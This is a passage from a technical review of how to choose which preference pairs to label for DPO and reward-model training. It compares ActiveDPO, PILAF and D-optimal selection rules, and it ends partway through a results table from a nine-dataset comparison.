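The features $\phi(x,y)$ come from the last hidden layer of the language model and stay fixed while $\theta$ changes. For a pair with feature difference $z = \phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$, the difference in implicit reward becomes

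$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2) = \beta\,(z^\top\theta - b), \qquad b = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

DPO is then logistic regression with a fixed offset $b$ for each pair. Apart from $b$ and the factor $\beta$, it is the same estimation problem as fitting the linear reward model that Das assumes. The feature difference $z$ is also the gradient difference of a log-linear policy, because the normalising term of $\pi_\theta$ depends only on the prompt and cancels.

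Let $\mu$ be the predicted probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$. The information in a set of labelled pairs is

$$H = \gamma I + \beta^2\sum_s \mu_s(1-\mu_s)\,z_s z_s^\top,$$

where $\gamma$ plays the part of $\lambda$ in APO's matrix. Kveton and colleagues use D-optimality, so they maximise the determinant of $H$. Finding the best set exactly is hard, and they add one pair at a time. With $v = \beta\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}\,z$, adding a pair changes the determinant to

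$$\det(H + vv^\top) = \det(H)\,\big(1 + v^\top H^{-1}v\big),$$

so the best next pair is the one with the largest value of

$$v^\top H^{-1}v = \beta^2\mu(1-\mu)\; z^\top H^{-1} z.$$

This is APO's squared confidence width multiplied by the variance of the predicted label. If two pairs have equal confidence widths, this rule ranks the one with the smaller difference in implicit reward first, while APL ranks the one with the larger difference first.

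The variance factor partly answers Zhao and Jun's objection to D-optimal designs, because it lowers the priority of pairs with a clear predicted winner. But it doesn't account for the interval's position relative to its width, so a near-tie keeps a factor close to the maximum of 0.25 even after enough labels have shown which response is slightly better.

### What Kveton and colleagues proved and tested

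The analysis bounds the maximum logit error, which is the largest error in the difference in implicit reward for any pair, relative to the optimal DPO policy. With high probability, this error shrinks as $d/\sqrt n$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels. Errors in the predicted preference probabilities are at most a quarter as large as the logit errors.

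The guarantee assumes a log-linear policy and a sufficiently varied pool. The pool must be varied because each pair can receive only one label, so an uncertain pair may stay uncertain if the pool contains no similar pairs. Kveton and colleagues give no upper bound on the constant that measures this problem. Like the guarantee of Scheid and colleagues, the rate is of little practical use at the scale of a language model. With 4,096 features and 5,000 labels, $d/\sqrt n$ is 58, while the other assumptions already limit the error to 2. Bringing $d/\sqrt n$ down to 2 takes about 4 million labels, even before constants and logarithms are included.

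The paper presents two algorithms, ADPO and ADPO+. ADPO chooses a pair, obtains its label and updates its estimates before choosing the next pair. ADPO+ is a pruning method that starts with labels for the whole pool, uses all of them to estimate the policy, and then chooses which labeled pairs to train on.

The first experiments used no language model, and their results matched the theory. Kveton and colleagues turned the image-classification datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 65,536 simulated comparisons each, with 384 features per comparison. They compared their algorithms, ADPO and ADPO+, with random selection, APO and APL's preference certainty. ADPO's maximum logit error was never larger than that of the other three methods, and with larger budgets it also had a lower average error and put a smaller share of pairs in the wrong order. ADPO+ did better still. On CIFAR-10, it needed fewer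 than 8,192 pairs to match the lowest maximum error that random selection reached with 32,768.

They then used 5,000 prompts from Nectar, a dataset of preferences between language-model responses, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and Microsoft's Phi-3. ADPO+ was clearly the best at lowering the DPO loss and widening the margin between preferred and rejected responses. ADPO, the only one of the two that could reduce a labelling budget, was only among the best three of five methods at larger budgets. Accuracy showed no clear pattern. Kveton and colleagues suspect that many of the responses were of similar quality, so small changes in the model reversed their order. Those reversals have little effect on the policy value, but the variance factor causes labels to be spent on just such closely matched pairs.

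All these measures describe how well a policy separates responses that already exist. They leave open whether the policy writes better ones.

### ActiveDPO's acquisition rule

ActiveDPO replaces the fixed features with gradients of the implicit reward. For each candidate pair, Lin and colleagues compute

$$g = \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

and score the pair by

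$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s g_s g_s^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the pairs selected so far. Like APO's confidence width, the score is high when $g$ points in a direction that earlier selections have hardly covered. Lin and colleagues leave $\lambda I$ out of the formula in their main text, but it appears in their appendix and the rule needs it. Their gradients have 8,192 dimensions after compression, and with 50 labels per round, the sum alone would have no inverse for at least 163 rounds.

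The reference model doesn't change during training, so the gradient of the implicit reward is $\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. ActiveDPO scores pairs with this gradient and doesn't use the value of the implicit reward. A pair therefore gets the same score whether the implicit rewards of its two responses are equal or far apart. ActiveDPO can also rank pairs in the first round, when every implicit reward is zero and APL cannot distinguish between them.

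A two-dimensional example shows how the rule spreads its choices. Suppose earlier selections have given $V$ the values 5 and 1 on its diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. The policy has already received a good deal of information in the first direction and little in the second. Three candidate pairs have the gradient differences $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$. Their scores are

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}} = 0.45, \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{0.36}{5} + 0.64} = 0.84, \qquad \sqrt{1} = 1,$$

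so ActiveDPO selects $(0,1)$. Adding that pair to $V$ raises the second diagonal entry from 1 to 2. The score of $(0.6,0.8)$ falls to $\sqrt{0.36/5 + 0.64/2} = 0.63$, while $(1,0)$ stays at 0.45. The pair $(0.6,0.8)$ is therefore next.

ActiveDPO makes this update after every selection, without waiting for the label, because $V$ contains only gradients. The annotator can therefore label 50 pairs at a time without receiving 50 versions of the same comparison, which is the problem Melo and colleagues found with plain BALD. The update makes repetition less likely but doesn't rule it out. An exact copy of $(0,1)$ would still score 0.71 after the first selection and would be selected before $(0.6,0.8)$.

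In ActiveDPO, unlike in the simplified version of APO, the labels affect selection in later rounds. Training on them changes the policy, which changes the gradients. ActiveDPO then recomputes the gradients of all past selections using the current policy.

### Making the gradients small enough to use

A gradient has one entry for every trainable parameter, which is too many to store for thousands of pairs. Lin and colleagues first use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The gradient then has only 1% or 2% as many entries as the model has parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is still at least 70 million numbers, and storing 3,000 such gradients at four bytes per number takes at least 840 gigabytes.

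They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix that maps it to 8,192 numbers, so the same 3,000 gradients now take about 100 megabytes. The acquisition rule is built from inner products, and by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection with enough dimensions approximately preserves these. In their tests, fewer dimensions gave worse results and more than 8,192 brought no further gain.

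Lin and colleagues also scale every gradient to norm 1, so that its size doesn't affect which pairs are selected. They are inconsistent about the bias this corrects, expecting unscaled gradients to favour short responses in one place and reporting a bias towards long ones in another. The discrepancy may come from how token log-probabilities are combined, since averaging them tends to shrink the gradient of a long response and summing them tends to enlarge it. Either way, scaling should weaken the link between response length and score. It improved results for Gemma-2B on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, but hardly mattered on TLDR, where summaries vary less in length.

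The largest remaining overhead is the gradient computation. APL needs only a forward pass of the language model for each response, whereas ActiveDPO also needs a backward pass. Lin and colleagues accept this because they expect annotation to cost much more than computation. That expectation is reasonable when experts supply the labels, but less obviously so when a language model does.

### Three acquisition rules on the same pairs

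To compare the rules, suppose the implicit rewards of the two responses differ by 4, 0 and 3 in the three pairs from the example. Both rules that need a matrix use $\mathrm{diag}(5,1)$, and $\beta = 1$.

| Gradient difference | Difference in implicit reward | APL | Kveton and colleagues | ActiveDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | **4** | 0.004 | 0.45 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | **0.178** | 0.84 |
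| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0.045 | **1** |

Each rule selects a different pair, marked in bold. APL selects the pair with the most confident prediction, although earlier labels cover its direction better than those of the other pairs. Kveton and colleagues' rule selects the predicted tie. ActiveDPO selects the pair whose direction is newest, although the predicted probability of its winner is already 95%.

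Lin and colleagues call their criterion forward-looking because the gradient shows how training on a pair would change the parameters. It gives the direction of the change, but the size also depends on the weight, which ActiveDPO ignores. If the label for $(0,1)$ agrees with the prediction, the weight is 0.05 and the policy will barely change. Ignoring the weight matters little early in training, when differences in implicit reward are small and every weight is near 0.5. It could waste labels later, which one could test with little extra work by multiplying ActiveDPO's squared score by the variance factor $\mu(1-\mu)$.

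### The bound behind ActiveDPO

The theory behind the score concerns very wide neural networks. As a network gets wider, training changes each parameter less, and the output becomes almost linear in the parameters:

$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\theta_0}(x,y) + \nabla r_{\theta_0}(x,y)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient at the start of training then serves as the fixed features in a linear reward model, so a confidence width like APO's can be computed even when the reward isn't linear in any known features. This approach is called neural tangent kernel theory.

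Lin and colleagues use it to prove that, with high probability,

$$\Big|\big[r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big]\Big| \;\le\; \nu\,s(x,y_1,y_2) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $s$ is proportional to ActiveDPO's score before any compression or scaling, $\nu$ is a factor common to all pairs, and $\varepsilon$ is an error that disappears as the network gets wider. The bound holds for every prompt and pair of responses, so a low score means the learned reward difference is close to the true one, while a high score means only that it might be wrong.

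The theorem covers a fully connected network that outputs the reward, whereas a language model is a transformer whose implicit reward is a ratio of probabilities for a whole response. Lin and colleagues argue separately that the result should carry over. They cite a proof that the kernel also stays constant during training for transformers. They also need to describe the trained transformer as a Gaussian process, and they acknowledge that nobody has a general proof of this. They leave that step to future work and point to experimental evidence.

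The theorem also requires a very wide network. Up to a logarithmic factor, $\varepsilon$ is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the width, so reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold requires a network about a million times as wide. The experiments also omit the penalty that the theorem adds for moving the parameters away from their starting values.

The theorem bounds only the error in the reward, even for the networks it covers. It doesn't prove that ActiveDPO needs fewer labels than random selection or produces a policy with a higher value. Das does bound the reward lost by the final policy, but under the stronger assumption of linearity. The theorem explains why the score is a sensible measure of uncertainty, but the evidence for using it on language models comes from the experiments.

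### ActiveDPO's experiments

Lin and colleagues tested three models, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, on TLDR summaries and WebGPT questions. They first fine-tuned each model on example answers. In every round, they trained it with DPO for four passes over the 50 new labels. They compared ActiveDPO with random selection, APO and APL by the average reward of responses to 100 prompts.

ActiveDPO's policies generally earned the highest rewards, though in one comparison the other methods had caught up by the last round. Lin and colleagues say that acquisition rules tend to perform more similarly on larger models and noisy datasets, which would make careful label selection less valuable in the settings developers care about. Measured by win rate against the initial model, ActiveDPO was generally ahead in the last few rounds.

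APL did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that its confident predictions were often wrong early on, which made the labels useful, and mostly right later, which made the labels redundant. The average-weight formula is consistent with this for the later rounds, because the weight falls as $q$ falls. But the explanation doesn't work for the first round, in which APL did well with Llama-2, because APL could only have chosen arbitrarily at that point. Its early lead was probably due to chance, which suggests that other differences of that size may be too.

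The comparison with APO is hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute APO's uneven performance to the assumption of a linear reward, but the lack of regenerated responses could also explain it. The comparisons with random selection and APL don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for ActiveDPO's rule.

Using one reward model for both labels and scores may favour ActiveDPO in particular. Its varied comparisons may teach the policy more about that reward model, including its errors, and learning those errors would also raise the average reward.

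The experiment used even APO's labels for DPO training, so it cannot show whether those labels would have produced an equally good policy in the two-stage pipeline that Das designed APO for.

### Whether different models need different labels

Lin and colleagues also argue that an acquisition rule should depend on the policy, because labels that help one model may not help another. To test this, they grouped training examples by similarity of meaning, split them into two non-overlapping sets, and fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2B on each. They divided the preference data into three subsets in the same way and trained both copies on each subset with DPO, producing six policies.

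The second subset gave one copy its best win rate and the other copy its worst. Lin and colleagues attribute this to each copy having missed part of the material during fine-tuning and needing different preference data to make up for it. The result agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model differed from policy to policy.

The test uses models that differ by design and large groups of data with different content. A developer could respond to such differences with a much simpler rule, such as labelling the topics that fine-tuning left out. The test also doesn't use ActiveDPO's scores, so it doesn't show that gradients identify which data would most improve each copy. A more direct test would use ActiveDPO to choose a set of data to label for each copy, then train each copy on its own set and, in a separate run, on the other's. If each copy improved more with its own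 set, ActiveDPO would be adapting usefully to the model.

A separate reward model can also use policy-specific labels. The online pipeline of Asghari and colleagues trains its reward model on the current policy's responses, so its choice of labels changes with the policy.

Lin and colleagues mistakenly group APL with methods that depend on a separate reward model or select data independently of the language model being trained. APL ranks pairs by the implicit reward of the current policy and has no other reward model. It already did what Lin and colleagues recommend, yet it did worse than random selection in their experiment with Llama-2. So using the policy's implicit reward doesn't by itself make an acquisition rule good. If ActiveDPO's advantage is real, it probably comes from how it measures uncertainty and avoids repetition, and a rule for a separate reward model can do both.

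## What DPO removes and what it leaves

The case for choosing labels through the policy therefore depends on what DPO changes. Lin and colleagues argue that labels that improve the implicit reward also improve the text the model writes, because the reward and the policy are the same network. Using one network would give DPO no advantage if every step of the two-stage pipeline worked perfectly.

### When both methods give the same policy

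Suppose developers use one set of labels twice. They train a policy on it with DPO, and they also fit a reward model to it and then find the best policy for that reward model. Both routes lead to the same policy under three conditions:

1. The reward model and the implicit reward can represent the same functions, apart from a constant for each prompt.
2. The labels cover enough pairs to determine every reward difference.
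3. Training reaches the exact optimum at each step, with the same $\beta$ and the same reference model.

DPO and reward-model training minimize the same loss. If their function classes also match and the data has good coverage, they have the same unique minimum. The fitted reward model then equals the DPO policy's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and the DPO policy is the best policy for that reward. This argument does not require the labels to be numerous or correct.

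Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove the corresponding result for unlimited data. When the functions match, the two methods reach the same policy value even if neither network can represent the true reward or the best policy. If the networks can represent both, either method finds the best policy, whether or not the functions match.

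Coverage fails easily. Suppose annotators in the four-response example compare only A with B and C with D. The scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 then fit the labels exactly as well as 1, 0, 3 and 2, although the resulting policies earn expected rewards of 2.49 and 0.97. The result of training therefore depends on how the network generalises, which may differ between DPO and a reward model.

An exact optimum may not exist. If annotators label each pair once and the network is flexible enough to fit every label, the loss keeps falling as the reward gaps grow, so the result depends on when developers stop training.

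When the conditions hold, no acquisition rule can favour DPO, because any set of labels produces the same policy with DPO as with a reward model. In the four-response example, correcting A and B therefore still helps far more than correcting C and D.

### Transfer loss disappears, but target mismatch remains

In practice PPO doesn't reach the optimum, a problem DPO avoids. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, as shown in the derivation of DPO. There is no later step where an improvement in that reward could be lost, so the transfer loss is zero.

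DPO's policy-optimisation error is zero by definition, even for a badly trained policy. If gradient descent stops short of the minimum of the DPO loss, the shortfall becomes an error in the implicit reward. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that when the two-stage pipeline optimises exactly, the difference between the methods depends on which of them learns the better reward.

A better implicit reward may also fail to produce better text. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model never generated a valid route.

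An implicit reward can provably separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin $\delta$ while the probability of a correct response grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a correct response that started at one in a billion would still appear at most about once in 45,000 attempts. The two-stage pipeline has the same limit, because its optimal policy also multiplies probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Developers using either method therefore have to evaluate the generated text as well as the ranking accuracy.

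Target mismatch also remains with DPO. ActiveDPO ranks pairs by how wrong the implicit reward difference might be and ignores how often a good policy would write either response. Lin and colleagues partly address this by sampling the pairs from the current policy, which keeps most unlikely responses out of the pool. In the four-response example, a policy with both mistakes would produce the pair A and B in 31% of draws and the pair C and D in 0.6%.

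But sampling only determines which pairs enter the pool, and the rule then picks 50 of those 3,000. At a rate of 0.6%, about 17 pairs in the pool would resemble C and D, and a rule that favors pairs with unfamiliar gradients could select all of them. The reply applies equally to a reward model trained online, like that of Asghari and colleagues.

### How PILAF brings labels closer to the policy value

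PILAF, the method of Feng and colleagues, reduces target mismatch by changing how the policy generates pairs. It starts from a difference between two gradients. For a pair of responses, let $u^*$ be the true reward difference, $\hat u$ the implicit reward difference, and $g$ the gradient of $\hat u$. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the policy value is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^* - \hat u)\,g\big],$$

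while DPO moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(u^*) - \sigma(\hat u))\,g\big].$$

Both directions bring the implicit reward difference closer to the true one. The gradient of the policy value $J$ weights each pair by the error in the reward difference, while DPO weights it by the error in the predicted preference probability. These weights differ because the sigmoid $\sigma$ is nearly flat for large differences. Suppose the implicit reward difference is too low by 1 on two pairs. If it is 0 instead of 1 on the first pair, the probability is off by 0.23. If it is 3 instead of 4 on the second, the probability is off by 0.03. The gradient of $J$ weights the two errors equally, but DPO gives almost eight times as much weight to the first pair, which is closer to a tie.

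For small errors, $\sigma(u^*) - \sigma(\hat u)$ is approximately $\sigma'(\hat u)(u^* - \hat u)$. Sampling each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\hat u)$ would therefore cancel the unwanted factor. This is easier than it looks, because

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\hat u)} = 2 + e^{\hat u} + e^{-\hat u}.$$

Ordinary sampling from the policy supplies the constant 2. The two exponentials come from pairs in which one response is drawn from a policy tilted towards the implicit reward and the other from a policy tilted away from it:

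$$\pi^+ \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{\hat r_\theta}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{-\hat r_\theta}.$$

In the earlier two-response example with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes A 73% of the time. The policy tilted towards the implicit reward writes A 88% of the time, and the one tilted away writes it 50% of the time.

The theoretical version mixes ordinary and tilted pairs in proportions that depend on the prompt, and reweights the prompts to match. Feng and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient then points in the direction that increases $J$ fastest, but only to first order, with an error that depends on the square of the mistakes in $\hat u$. The bound on this error also grows quickly with the largest allowed reward $R$, because it contains the factor $0.1(1+e^{2R})$, which is already about 40 when $R = 3$. The theorem is therefore informative only when the implicit reward is already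 close to the true one. Shi and colleagues warn that online DPO may converge badly or even diverge when the rewards are large or the fit is poor.

PILAF samples pairs with large implicit differences more often than ordinary sampling does, whereas Kveton and colleagues' rule favours ties. PILAF gives a pair with a difference of 3 about 5.5 times the sampling weight of a tie, which compensates for the lower information in that pair's label. Near the optimum, this makes the information matrix proportional to $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix that determines how much each error lowers $J$. If the network can represent the true reward, the resulting loss in $J$ scales with the number of parameters divided by the number of labels. A language model has billions of parameters, so this rate gives no useful guarantee for a budget of a few thousand labels.

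The practical version omits the normalising constants and uses tilted pairs half the time. It applies the tilt one token at a time, by combining the policy's logits $h_\theta$ with the reference model's logits $h_{\text{ref}}$:

$$(1+\beta)\,h_\theta - \beta\,h_{\text{ref}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\beta)\,h_\theta + \beta\,h_{\text{ref}}.$$

Sampling a tilted response requires running both models, so generating a pair takes on average 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary sampling. The number of labels stays the same.

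### PILAF's results on Llama-3.1-8B

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts with $\beta = 0.1$. A public reward model, Skywork, labelled the pairs and measured the policies' rewards. Iterative DPO labels a pair for every prompt before each round of training, while in online DPO the policy generates new pairs for every training step. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero and PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling, so every run began from a partly trained policy.

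The PILAF paper compares its method with three alternatives. Ordinary sampling draws both responses from the policy. Best-of-8 draws eight and sends the annotator those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. Hybrid sampling takes one response from the policy and one from the reference model, and also modifies the DPO loss.

| Method | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: $J$ | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: $J$ |
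|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

(The online $J$ for hybrid sampling looks like a mistake, since its reward and KL divergence give −8.07. It comes last either way.)

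PILAF has the highest $J$ in both settings, but most of its advantage over ordinary sampling comes from a lower KL divergence. Higher reward accounts for 0.36 of the 1.38 improvement in $J$ in iterative DPO, and only 0.08 of the 0.69 improvement online. Developers who judge a policy by $J$ should value these gains, but those who look only at average reward would barely notice the online improvement. In iterative DPO, however, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues count as a reduction of roughly 40% in labels and computation.

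The advantage was larger when online DPO started from a policy that had overfitted an old dataset. In that setting, PILAF reached a final $J$ of −6.19, compared with −7.93 for ordinary sampling. The results don't include a measure of variation between runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are. The experiments also don't include an acquisition rule such as ActiveDPO's, which developers could use to choose among the pairs PILAF generates.

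In an appendix, Feng and colleagues extend PILAF from DPO to PPO by using a reward model's score in place of the implicit reward. They show that the gradients align in the same way if the policy is always the exact optimum for the current reward model. That assumption excludes transfer loss, and they did not test the PPO version. Still, the analysis suggests that developers can reduce target mismatch in either pipeline by changing which responses they send to annotators.

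### Scoring responses that nobody has labelled

The original form of DPO learns only from labelled pairs. In the two-stage pipeline, a reward model can score any number of new responses without further labels, so the policy can learn from far more text than annotators have read. DPO's implicit reward can also score new responses, but may be less accurate than a reward model.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024; not the ActiveDPO team) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model. They trained three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets and tested each on five others. The two kinds of reward were about equally accurate on new examples from the training dataset. On the other datasets, the explicit reward model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The implicit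 reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

The implicit reward also did worse when the prompts came from the same source but a different language model had written the responses. Active learning causes a similar change, because each round of training alters the responses the policy writes. Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which ranks pairs by the size of the implicit reward difference, could then use unreliable scores to choose which pairs to label. ActiveDPO's rule depends on these scores less directly because it uses only gradients.

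Lin, Seto and colleagues also tested how much each kind of reward could improve a policy without new human labels. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 5.88% to 10.09% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions. They then generated responses to new prompts, used one of the two rewards to choose the better response in each pair, and continued training with DPO. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.86% with the explicit reward model and 11.13% with the implicit reward.

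In theory, the policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, so it has little to learn from that reward. An explicit reward model can correct the policy because the two generalise differently from the same labels. The test covers only one small model and one benchmark, but it is the best evidence here that switching entirely to DPO wastes some of the information in annotators' labels. It also shows that developers can keep a reward model without using PPO.

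### Why wording matters more to the implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues trace the weaker generalisation to the way a language model's output layer works. Take responses of a single token, and suppose training changes only this layer. Each token $y$ has its own row of weights $U_y$, and $h_x$ is the network's internal representation of the prompt. The difference in log-probability between two responses is

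$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) = (U_{y_w} - U_{y_l})^\top h_x.$$

If annotators prefer "yes" to "no", DPO changes only the rows for those two tokens. However many times annotators label that pair, the implicit rewards of "sure" and "never" stay equal, so the model's accuracy on "sure" versus "never" is no better than chance. An explicit reward model applies one shared set of weights to its representation of the whole response. If the network represents "sure" and "yes" in similar ways, a label favoring one also raises the score of the other.

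Real responses have many tokens, and training normally changes the whole network. To test whether the problem remained under these conditions, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both had perfect accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. A likely reason is that two ways of saying the same thing compete for probability, so training the model to write one can make the other less likely.

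They then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary chat or mathematics data. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
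| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin, Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward did much better than the explicit one when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, so their results don't show that the implicit reward generalises worse in every situation. They leave the reason to future work. The two studies' results also conflict on new examples from the training dataset, where Lin, Seto and colleagues found almost no difference between the two rewards.

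DPO's sensitivity to wording may give ActiveDPO's selection rule an advantage. A rule based on fixed features, such as APO's, may treat two paraphrases as nearly identical and select only one for labelling. If DPO learns little about a paraphrase from a label on the original, labelling both could be worthwhile. ActiveDPO computes its gradients from the policy, so it might detect that the second wording still needs a label. This would be a good reason for developers who have already chosen DPO to use the policy to select what to label. It is a weaker reason to choose DPO in the first place, since an explicit reward model might not need the second label.

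### When a network cannot represent the right answer

The conditions for equivalence also fail if one of the networks is too limited. Shi and colleagues work out which method performs better in each case, assuming unlimited labels and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO is at least as good |
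| **Policy network cannot** | Two-stage pipeline is at least as good | Either may win |

The case for DPO is strongest when the reward model is more limited than the policy. In the two-stage pipeline, fitting the reward model can only lose information from the labels, and the policy then learns from a distorted version of them. Developers have often used a reward model much smaller than the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

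With a limited policy network, the advantage shifts to the two-stage pipeline. Take responses A, B, C and D with true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose the network can represent only two policies. The first corresponds to scores of 2, 3, 1 and 0, which reverse A and B. The second corresponds to scores of 3, 1, 0 and 2, which put A first but overrate D. DPO selects the first policy because its average loss over all pairs is 0.56, compared with 0.80 for the second. A two-stage pipeline with the correct reward selects the second, because its average true reward is 2.63, compared with 2.10 for the first, and both have the same KL divergence from the reference model.

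Better sampling may not fix this. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which DPO with PILAF's sampling does no better than ordinary DPO, and both do worse than the two-stage pipeline. PILAF's guarantee on the final loss in $J$ doesn't apply there because it requires a policy network that can represent the optimum.

If both networks are limited in the same way, DPO and the two-stage pipeline perform equally well when they train on a fixed distribution of pairs. Under the same limits, online DPO can beat the pipeline by sampling from the current policy. But the pipeline in this comparison fits its reward model only once, on responses from the reference model, so online DPO's advantage may come from updating the data, which developers can also do with a reward model.

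Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using another model as the true reward. The two-stage pipeline did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and supplied a perfect reward model. DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted. DPO also did better when they limited both, apparently because the reward model was so weak.

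### How much each method learns from a few labels

When labels are scarce, a policy may be harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score the finished response, but a policy assigns a probability to each token in turn, so it must also learn how good the possible continuations are. The policy can therefore be complicated even when the reward is simple.

Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can need more labels than a reward model in a task with two-token responses. The reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ labels, a suitable reward model has a squared error of about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. They cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for an effective reward model. With 4,096 features, DPO would need about 1.6 to 2.9 times as many labels as the reward model to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

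Even this moderate advantage depends on a fitting method that limits the number of features, which takes too much computation in general. A faster method has a proved error bound of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, but this is worse than $d/n$ when $n$ is around $d^2$ or larger, the only range where the lower bound for DPO applies. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method. In the log-linear setting of Kveton and colleagues, where one set of weights scores whole responses, DPO and reward-model training need the same number of labels.

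Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preferences about safety or overall quality, both with DPO and as an explicit reward model. When labels were few, the explicit reward model learned the preferences better, which favours training a reward model first and then using reinforcement learning. But the researchers compared only the learned rewards, and some of the advantage could disappear during reinforcement learning. A developer could avoid that step by choosing which preferences to label for an explicit reward model, then using the model to label new pairs for DPO. Lin, Seto and colleagues used a reward model this way, but trained it on a fixed set of labels.

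## Selection rules compared at equal labelling budgets

A developer can use DPO to train a policy on labels collected for a separate reward model, but this works only if the same labels suit both. Melikidze and colleagues (ICML 2026) ran the broadest test of this. They built nine datasets from the same prompts, changing only the rule that picks which two responses to compare, and trained both a reward model and a DPO policy on each.

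### Nine datasets, each used twice

Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each responded to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, so the pool contained both excellent and very poor answers. An ensemble of 20 small reward networks estimated uncertainty. In each round, the selection rule picked one pair of responses for each of 64 prompts, a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters judged each pair, and the ensemble trained on the labels collected so far. The ensemble used features from an existing Skywork reward model, which had already learned from many preferences that are not included in the labelling budget.

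The rules compared include random choice, MaxMin, the UltraFeedback recipe, infomax and double Thompson sampling. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of winning, then pairs it with the rival it is least certain to beat. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with one from the 0.6-billion version and treats the larger model's response as the better one, so it needs no labels.

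Melikidze and colleagues added two rules for finding pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest chance of beating the other under optimistic estimates of the rewards. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest.

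They then trained fresh copies of Tulu 3 8B SFT on each finished dataset, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The policy gain in the table averages results on GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions), TruthfulQA (factual questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat). The first row is UltraFeedback with its original response pairs.

| Dataset | Responses judged per prompt | Judge's mean score, preferred / rejected | Reward-model gain (RewardBench 2) | Policy gain after DPO |
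|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback | 4 | – | +0.295 | +0.037 |
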